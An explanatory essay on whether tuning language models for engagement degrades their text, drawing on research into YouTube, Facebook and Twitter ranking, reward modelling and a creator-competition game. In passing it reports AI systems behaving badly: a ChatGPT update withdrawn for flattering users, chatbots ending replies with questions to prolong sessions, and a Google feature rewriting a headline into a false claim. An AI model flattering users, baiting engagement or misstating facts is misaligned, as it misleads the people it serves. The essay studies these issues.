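# Engagement optimisation and the quality of AI-generated text

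## The claim and the terms it needs

Engagement optimisation means training, tuning or selecting a system to raise some measure of engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, time in the product or return visits. It spread with recommender systems, which select and rank existing items for each user of a site such as YouTube or Facebook. Many researchers and journalists blame it for the clickbait on those sites (text that attracts clicks by promising more than the content delivers) and for their sensational text, which heightens emotion, threat or novelty beyond what the facts support. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write new text instead of selecting existing items, and companies can tune them on the same kinds of signal. Whether their text then gets worse in the same way is disputed.

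In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the plain news headline "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" to make it more appealing. The result was "Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets." It describes the same event, but it turns the boom into a frenzy and adds high stakes, which the original headline doesn't mention. The model chose each word using its usual probabilities plus a bonus for words that a second, smaller model associated with exaggeration. Nobody showed either version to readers, so the example doesn't establish whether text written for clicks gets more of them.

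The Upworthy Research Archive records real clicks from headline tests that Upworthy, an American news site, ran between 2013 and 2015. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reprints two headlines that Upworthy tested on the same article, showing each visitor one at random. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew clicks from 0.27% of those who saw it. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree.", which leaves out the superhero's name, drew clicks from 1.20%, more than four times the rate. Neither headline is sober news writing, and the pair is not typical, because Jung and An picked it by a rule that looked for cases language models had misjudged.

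### Engagement and its signals

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses "engagement" to mean any score "defined only in terms of the moment-to-moment actions of the user". Platforms use such scores because they learn within seconds whether someone clicked. A platform may care about revenue, or about whether people are glad they came, but it cannot trace either back to one decision about one post. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it wants. A broader definition, more convenient for chatbots, includes any measured interaction with a product, such as a return visit days later.

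People give these signals at different times, so the signals probably favour different text. People click before they read the text, so a click can depend only on the headline or subject line. They give a like or a thumbs-up after at least some reading, which favours text that pleases them immediately, and bad advice in a warm tone may well get one. People reply when the text gives them something to respond to, and a provocation works as well as an honest question. Session length increases with anything that delays the end of a conversation, such as a longer answer, an offer of more, or an answer so incomplete that the user has to ask again. It is harder to use a trick to make people return after a week, though they may come back out of habit or attachment as well as because they found the text useful.

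Jung and An give some evidence that the signals are not interchangeable. Models that had learned from past behaviour could predict from text alone which headline drew more clicks and which short video got more likes per view, with accuracy well above chance. They did little better than chance at predicting how long people watched a video.

Signals also differ in how much a person has to do. Thumbs and surveys are explicit feedback, while watching to the end or scrolling past is implicit. Platforms rely on implicit feedback because they have much more of it, but Narayanan objects that it records automatic, emotional reactions better than considered ones. Companies also define engagement differently. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company doesn't measure success by "time spent or clicks", and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also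 says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is also engagement in the wider sense of the term.

### How a recommender selects and how a developer steers a model

A recommender writes nothing. From an inventory that can run to billions of posts it first takes a few hundred candidates by a fast, rough method. It then estimates how likely this user is to click, like, comment on or keep watching each candidate, going by what similar users did with similar items. In Narayanan's account the target is generally a weighted combination of signals, which in its simplest form is

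score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(user u takes action k on item i).

The feed ranks posts roughly from highest score to lowest, after adjustments such as a limit on how much of it one author can fill. The choice of signal matters a good deal. In 2012, after clickbait thumbnails had become ubiquitous, YouTube switched from click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it) to expected watch time. A recommender affects the writing itself only through people, who see which posts spread and produce more like them. Optimising a language model changes the writing directly, because the model produces the text.

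A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then adjusts its behaviour through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses written by people or by existing models.

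Another ingredient is the reward model, a separate model that predicts how well a piece of text will score with people. In the standard recipe, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, the reward model gives each response a number r, and training adjusts those numbers to fit

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal numbers mean an even chance; a lead of 1 means about 73%.

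Much the same formula can predict clicks instead of paid raters' preferences. Jung and An trained such a predictor, though not to guide a writer. One of their models gives headline h the click rate σ(a + ℓ(h)), where a is the appeal of the article, common to all its headlines, and ℓ(h) is what the wording adds. Without the term a, the model would credit a dull headline for clicks that came from the story's appeal. For the Batman pair, the observed click rates correspond to a gap of about 1.5 between the two values of ℓ.

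Reinforcement learning puts the scores to work. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. A common objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the average reward for response y to prompt x, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Here π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, KL a measure of how far their probabilities have diverged, and β the weight of the penalty. In production r is a mixture. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and it credits the set of signals and their relative weights with shaping the behaviour that results. The weights do the same job as the wₖ in a recommender's score.

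Rejection sampling is a cruder method in which the model writes several candidates, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best one to show the user or to use in further fine-tuning. Selection gets stricter as the number of candidates grows. With sixteen, the one kept typically comes from about the top 6% of the model's usual output, as ranked by the scorer.

The last term is the A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on real users. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and judges the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes this to mean testing engagement time, though OpenAI's phrase doesn't specify what the patterns include. An A/B test doesn't change the model itself, but a company that always ships the winning version is slowly optimising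 for whatever the test measures. Narayanan points out that such tests tend to miss gradual disappointment, because companies can seldom run one for six months, and harm to society at large, because it affects both groups of users equally and so produces no difference between them.

Engagement can enter at any of these points. A developer can fine-tune on replies users liked, or add a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering people. The developer can also give that signal more weight, keep the candidate with the highest predicted click rate, or ship the version with the longer sessions. Engagement can enter without user data too, through a written instruction to end on a question or, as with Aperstein and colleagues, through a scorer for devices that the designers expected to attract readers.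 If a finished chatbot ends every reply with a question, it is hard to identify the cause, because the reply looks the same whether it results from session lengths, raters who liked the courtesy, or a standing instruction.

### The claim in three parts

The transfer claim holds that engagement objectives degrade generated text as critics say they degrade recommended content. It bundles together three statements that need different evidence:

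1. Engagement signals reward sensational or inflated text. Inflated text is text that someone has made longer, more emphatic or more flattering without adding substance.
2. Optimisation for those signals moves a model's text in that direction.
3. The resulting loss of quality is systematic, and ordinary safeguards do not remove it.

Researchers can test what the signals reward without training anything, by holding the article fixed, varying the wording and counting the clicks. To show that optimisation changes a model, they have to compare it with itself before tuning or, better, with a copy that had the same tuning on a different signal, since almost any tuning alters style. The statement about safeguards needs the most evidence. The loss would have to appear across several models, tasks and signals, and persist despite the precautions a competent developer takes anyway, such as a second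 reward for accuracy, the drift penalty, a clickbait filter, or testers who read the output before release.

One statement can be true when another is false. Sensational headlines might win clicks even if light tuning on clicks hardly changes a model. A tuned model might become sensational because its reward model was wrong about readers, who would have clicked on the plain version. Engagement and quality can also rise together, most obviously when the earlier text was dull or unclear.

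### What counts as worse text

"Quality" covers six dimensions here, and a model can get worse on one while improving on another.

| Dimension | What makes text worse | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statements that the facts or the source do not support | Human fact-checkers; a language model that compares text with source |
| Proportion | Emphasis out of scale with the event or the evidence | Human raters or a model as judge, with the source at hand |
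| Length | More words without more substance | Word counts, plus a judgement of substance |
| Emotional tone | More fear, outrage or excitement than the matter warrants | Counts of emotional words; classifiers; human ratings |
| Flattery | Praise or agreement that the user's work or opinion has not earned | A model as judge; tests of whether an answer changes once the user states a view |
| Prompts to continue | Closing questions, offers and teasers that do nothing for the user | Counts, plus a judgement of purpose |

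Text can become less accurate without becoming more emotional. The technology site Ars Technica ran a headline warning readers not to expect console pricing for an upcoming games machine. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reported that an AI feature in Google's Discover news feed replaced it with a false headline, "Steam Machine price revealed". Google kept the feature, saying it "performs well for user satisfaction", according to Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Neither report establishes which signal, if any, Google used to tune the headlines.

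Proportion is the hardest of the six to measure. Aperstein and colleagues list ten headline devices and describe a measured and an inflated use of each. For example, a headline can leave out some detail but keep the central fact, or it can hide the central fact to make readers click. A question can raise a real uncertainty or assume a false premise. Counting devices will not distinguish the two uses. Jung and An count seven surface features of headlines, including question marks, digits and negations. These counts are quick and repeatable, but they don't measure whether the article justified the wording.

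Length and prompts to continue are easier to count, and OpenAI has treated both as faults to correct. Its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", and in the May 2026 notes OpenAI promises fewer overly long responses.

Human raters and model judges can weigh context, but they have their own preferences, and a judge trained on human approval may share the raters' preference for length or praise. The trained classifier that Aperstein and colleagues built separated clickbait from plain headlines almost perfectly on its test set, but a language model had written all the clickbait and journalists all the plain headlines, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of writer apart. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) reports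 that general-purpose models detect clickbait passably without special training, though specialised training still improves the results.

### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

In May 2025 Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, accused AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" with follow-up questions (reported in Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*). That September Lila Shroff of The Atlantic named such tactics "chatbait" (quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*). After the GPT-4o update, Carrigan saw growing evidence that an optimisation strategy like social media's was shaping chatbots' personalities (*How will generative AI firms seek to optimise their models*).

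The fullest recent statement of the claim is *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, published in June 2026 by Brady and Finkel, two Northwestern University professors. They expect advertising, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT early in 2026, to push design decisions towards increasing time on the platform, and therefore towards flattery. They answer the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by saying that the problem is the business model, not the technology. They are making a forecast about incentives and do not show that anyone has yet trained a chatbot on session length.

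Most of the doubters are addressing a different question. In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that chatbots may be the opposite of social media, in a column discussed in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He had tested the most widely used chatbots on political questions, and all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. This finding describes chatbots as they were that spring, so it is compatible with Brady and Finkel's forecast. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, calls the two kinds of platform "vastly different", but it is arguing against copying social media law, not about training.

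Aperstein and colleagues come closest to denying the transfer claim itself. They regard clickbait as ordinary persuasion carried too far, which happens when a system rewards appeal without constraint, and conclude that optimising for engagement need not produce it. Their evidence is a handful of rewritten headlines that they did not test on readers.

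## What engagement ranking did to video and social media content

The transfer claim depends on the assumption that engagement ranking made recommended content worse. Ranking could do this by showing people more of the clickbait and outrage that creators already produce, which resembles rejection sampling, where the best-scoring of a model's drafts are kept. It could also work more slowly, as creators notice which posts spread and make more like them, which is closer to training a model with reinforcement learning.

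### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube chose its suggested videos to get views. In a blog post that August, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company admitted that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender, gives an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a title that promises them and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer then tries one suggestion after another, and a system that counts clicks records each as a success even when the video disappoints.

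YouTube switched to watch time on March 15, 2012, according to Business Insider. Later that year it announced the same change for its search results, Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%. The number of visitors stayed the same, and by May the average watch time had risen to four minutes, from one minute the year before. Because this compares two years, it includes the effects of any other changes to the site. YouTube also had commercial reasons for the switch. In its blog post, the company noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and promised its partners more revenue.

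To rank by watch time, YouTube had to predict it. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe the system, and RPubs' write-up of the paper reproduces the weighting. Each training example is an impression, one occasion on which a user saw a video on offer. The user either clicked and watched for some time T, or didn't click. The engineers trained a neural network that ends in a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, but they weighted each clicked impression by its watch time and each unclicked one by 1. Such a model learns odds, here the total weight of the clicked impressions divided by the total weight of the unclicked ones. With N impressions, of which users clicked k,

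odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = E(T) / (1 − p),

where E(T) is the average watch time per impression, counting an unclicked video as zero, and p = k/N is the click-through rate. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which sets out this derivation, puts p at around 0.01. Dividing by 1 − p then changes the result by only about 1%, so the odds are very nearly the expected watch time.

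Suppose YouTube offers two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 50 clicks, but those viewers leave after ten seconds. The other has an honest thumbnail and gets 10 clicks, and those viewers stay for five minutes. The misleading video ranks higher by click-through rate, at 5% to 1%, but the honest one ranks higher by total watch time, at 3,000 seconds to 500. In a passage quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), Covington and Adams say they chose watch time because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish.

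But expected watch time is still the click-through rate multiplied by the average time per click, so a lurid thumbnail helps any video that can hold the people it attracts. Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019) that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow doesn't go that far, but he says that in 2015, three years after the switch, YouTube noticed sensationalistic tabloid videos on people's homepages and took steps to demote them.

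In 2016, according to Bergen and Shaw, YouTube changed its recommender to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Survey respondents rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few viewers respond, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos, and it checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of the training data.

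Satisfaction is also a flawed proxy, because loyal fans give glowing ratings to the people they already follow. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore added a signal from human evaluators, who judge whether a video is inaccurate or misleading. A model extends their judgements to the rest of the site.

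### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and show less from publishers and businesses. He promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

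Internal documents show another motive. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Narayanan reconstructs it as a weighted sum of predicted actions, of the kind most feeds use, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

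The weights gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. A comment that angrily objected to a post counted as much as one that agreed with it. Before the adjustment for closeness, a post that drew a significant comment from 1% of viewers scored the same as one that 30% liked.

The change partly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

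The angry-face reaction gives a cleaner test of a single signal. Facebook weighted emoji reactions at five times a like, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. When Facebook later cut the angry face's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. Hagey and Horwitz describe a similar result from 2020, when Facebook reduced a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on far down a chain of reshares. The change at first covered only civic and health information, and early tests showed that it helped limit false content.

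Nobody outside the company can check the size of these effects, because the press accounts of the tests don't give samples or margins of error. But the tests applied different weights to the same users and the same supply of posts, so they are better evidence about ranking than publishers' complaints. Narayanan also suspects that Facebook's attempt to fix its ranking in 2020 gave divisive posts a further advantage, because it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. No leaked document confirms this.

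### Twitter's ranked feed against a chronological one

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and politicians. Words that referred to the opposing political side predicted sharing better than anything else they measured. The associated increase in shares was 4.8 times that for negative emotional words. But people mostly saw these posts because they followed the accounts, so the pattern may reflect whom they chose to follow as much as algorithmic ranking.

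Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with the latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's engagement-ranked feed, hiding them from view as it did so, while the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets, judging the author's emotions, their own emotions, any hostility towards a political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers randomised only the order of the ratings. Nobody had to use a different feed, and the study compared each person's ratings of the two sets of tweets.

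The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would put the average ranked tweet above about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
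| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after the tweet | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm therefore raised anger, most of all in political tweets. People wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed, though across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of readers to judge the text of the tweets. They also cite a separate audit of Twitter by Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), which found that the ranked feed selected more emotional tweets than a chronological one.

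The study's design limits the conclusions it can support. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated ten tweets from each feed one by one, which isn't how people scroll. The ranked feed also included tweets from accounts that the user didn't follow. Cooper and Arnao, who argue in ProMarket that engagement ranking lowers the quality of social media, say that such accounts produce roughly half of X's recommended posts. The algorithm may therefore have added some of the extra anger by introducing new authors, rather than by favouring the angrier tweets of accounts the user already followed.

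Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored the tweets each person had rated 1 if the person wanted to see more like them, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-ranked one. It was also less partisan, because people had mostly rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed became calmer partly by becoming more agreeable to its readers, which in a chatbot would look a lot like flattery. The simulation could choose only from some twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell considerably without the tilt towards the reader's own side.

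Later field experiments changed people's own feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. They moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer of the posts changed how people felt about the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment measured the effect of hostile posts on readers, not how many such posts a feed optimised for engagement would show.

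Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, came closer to testing the algorithm itself. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, but their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. One explanation is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If so, a chronological feed is not a clean baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own audit.

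### What creators learn to make

A ranking can change what people make only if they notice what it rewards, and many creators did notice, or thought they had. In its 2012 post, YouTube mentioned creators who had shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, and others who had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. The company told both groups that they had misread the system. TikTok gives a lot of weight to whether people watch to the end, which Narayanan suggests may be why videos under 15 seconds still dominated there after the app began to allow longer ones. An engagement signal can therefore push creators toward longer or shorter videos, depending on whether it counts minutes or completions.

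Facebook's 2018 change drew more pointed complaints. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that autumn about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He was not a neutral source, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change.

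Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to Hagey and Horwitz, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Polish parties described the result as a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. All these parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own attacks, and nobody appears to have counted the Polish party's posts. Hagey and Horwitz offer only one count, a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. It covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking.

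*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on learning. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. On average, people who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet went on to express more outrage, as reinforcement learning would predict. The observational data can't exclude every other cause, since a scandal can raise both the likes and the outrage. The team therefore also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, and found the same effect when they controlled the feedback people received on a simulated platform.

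The study also found that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to feedback on their own tweets and relied more on the norms around them. It shows that creators learn from engagement, but it does not measure how much ranking adds to that learning, because friends would reward outrage with likes in a purely chronological feed too. Ranking probably adds something, because it gives a successful post a larger audience and therefore more likes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models the competition for that audience as a game between creators.

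### Audits that found little effect, or the opposite one

Critics accused YouTube's recommender of leading ordinary viewers step by step to extremist videos. Several groups tested this with automated accounts. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000. Audits in which bots or people follow a fixed viewing rule have found that blindly following the recommender leads to ideologically biased suggestions. But studies that tracked real users over months found that their consumption of radical videos didn't grow with time or session length, and that it closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web.

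*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither method answers the causal question. If a bot that follows recommendations ends up with partisan videos, the recommender caused this only if the user would otherwise have watched something less partisan. To test this, the researchers selected 125 real viewing histories (32 centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing) from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

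On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that followed the person. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. It didn't change significantly over the 60 steps, so the researchers found no drift towards more extreme videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but persisted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that user preference matters more than the recommender, which if anything has a moderating effect.

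This is strong evidence against the claim that the recommender radicalises its users, at least for the period it covers. The histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, after YouTube had begun in 2019 to demote "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Goodrow says this cut the time American non-subscribers spent watching such videos from recommendations by 70%. The bots therefore tested an engagement recommender that already demoted borderline content. Their baseline also doesn't reflect preference alone, because the real people had seen YouTube's recommendations while building up those histories.

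Opinions change little even when researchers deliberately slant recommendations. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, then asked about their views on policy. The slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on those views, though the exposure was short and the researchers caution that such experiments can't reliably detect very small effects. On Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues (2023) measured users' dislike of the opposing party for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm. Milli and colleagues caution against reading too much into that result, because an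 experiment that changes only some individuals' feeds leaves the incentives of publishers and politicians as they were, so it can't detect any effect that works through what creators produce.

User choice and algorithmic influence are also harder to separate than the debate suggests. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 YouTube users after the 2020 US election. YouTube was more likely to recommend videos about the election's legitimacy to users who doubted it. The recommender was serving an interest those users probably already had, as YouTube designed it to do, but it was also giving them more material on their doubts. Even if users' preferences shape a feed more than the algorithm does, the feed can still be inaccurate or disproportionate.

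### Which signals raised which content

The evidence supports the claim that particular engagement signals promoted particular kinds of content, which is narrower than the popular premise. The quality of that evidence varies considerably between signals.

| Signal | What rose with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks (YouTube, before 2012) | Misleading and sexualised thumbnails | The company's own account |
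| Watch time (YouTube, from 2012) | Time per view; perhaps outlandish and tabloid videos | Company figures; critics in Bergen and Shaw |
| Comments and reshares (Facebook, from 2018) | Divisive posts; false and toxic content | Leaked research in Hagey and Horwitz |
| Angry-face reactions (Facebook) | Misinformation and disturbing content | Effect of setting the weight to zero, in Nieman Lab |
| Combined engagement (Twitter, 2023) | Anger, partisanship, hostility to the other side | Audit by Milli and colleagues |
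| Likes and shares as feedback to authors (Twitter) | Outrage in the same people's later tweets | Observation and experiments by Brady and colleagues |

This record contains surprisingly little evidence that ranking by clicks promoted clickbait, although that is the most familiar charge. The engineers' account of what their click-trained system promoted is credible because they were well placed to know. But YouTube's published explanations give figures for views and watch time, not counts of misleading thumbnails before and after 2012.

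It is also not established that bad content engages people most. Goodrow reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Facebook users stayed as active as before when the company gave the angry reaction zero weight in its ranking. Narayanan's essay describes a counterexample from 2021, when Facebook trained a model on user surveys to demote posts that people considered "bad for the world". Facebook found that people then opened the app less often, and it deployed a weaker version. Whether demoting bad content reduces engagement seems to depend on which content a company demotes and how it measures engagement.

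Most of these studies did not measure whether content was sensational. Milli and colleagues assessed whether a tweet was angry, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the politics of the channel that published a video. Neither team compared an item's wording with the facts behind it, so they could not distinguish justified anger from exaggeration or detect an exaggerated headline on a politically moderate channel.

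## Formal models of engagement as a proxy for quality

Audits can measure what an engagement-ranked feed contains, but they seldom explain why. Formal models start with assumptions about readers, writers and rewards, and derive the consequences. They can't show that those assumptions hold for any real product, but they can show which assumptions lead to bad content. Some of these formal models apply to language models as well as to feeds.

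### Creators who compete for a ranking

In the game that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, several creators each make one item and decide how much quality Q and how much gaming G to put into it. Gaming means tricks such as clickbait, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the user. The platform looks at the items a user would be willing to consume and shows the one with the highest engagement score. Its creator wins a prize worth 1. In the simplest version,

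engagement = Q + G

creator's cost = Q + γG

user's benefit = Q − G/t + α.

Here γ (between 0 and 1) is the cost of gaming relative to quality, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort. Users refuse any item with negative benefit.

Gaming takes less effort than quality to raise the score, so creators would use nothing else if users put up with it. Since users don't, a creator adds tricks until the user is close to refusing, and can then add more only by also improving the item. Quality and gaming therefore rise together at equilibrium, where no creator gains by changing plans. A carefully researched video with a lurid thumbnail fits this pattern. With t = 1 and α = 0, every item has Q = G, so an item with twice the tricks also has twice the quality.

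The supporting data are weak. Immorlica and colleagues took the Twitter survey data of Milli and colleagues and used likes as a proxy for quality and readers' ratings of the author's anger as a proxy for gaming. The two measures had a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are an engagement signal, so the same correlation would appear if anger attracted likes.

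The game also implies that making gaming more expensive can lower quality. Take two creators, again with t = 1 and α = 0. Neither will spend more than the prize is worth, and at equilibrium each picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). The platform shows the higher-scoring item, so the average quality that users consume is

2 / (3(1 + γ)).

Average quality is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort, 0.44 when it takes half as much effort as quality, and close to 0.33 when the two take nearly the same effort. Creators still need the tricks to win, so they divert effort to them from quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may do well to publish their ranking formulas, which makes gaming easier. This advice holds only while gaming takes less effort than quality. If γ rose above 1 in this example, creators would drop the tricks and average quality would return to 0.67.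 Making gaming slightly harder could therefore lower quality, even though making it much harder would raise it.

Higher quality doesn't necessarily leave users better off, because the tricks that come with it can cancel the benefit. Suppose α is positive, so that even a plain item is worth something. If the platform recommended items at random, effort would not improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so creators would make plain items and users would get α. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks that use up some or all of that benefit. When all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking is therefore always worse for them than random recommendation. When α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system.

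When the audience is mixed, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues construct an example of each, with two kinds of user, in a version of the game about watch time. Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If users differ widely, each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest.

The game also assumes that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it. Clickbait works because users don't know this, so the model may understate the harm from ranking by clicks.

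### Users who want one thing and do another

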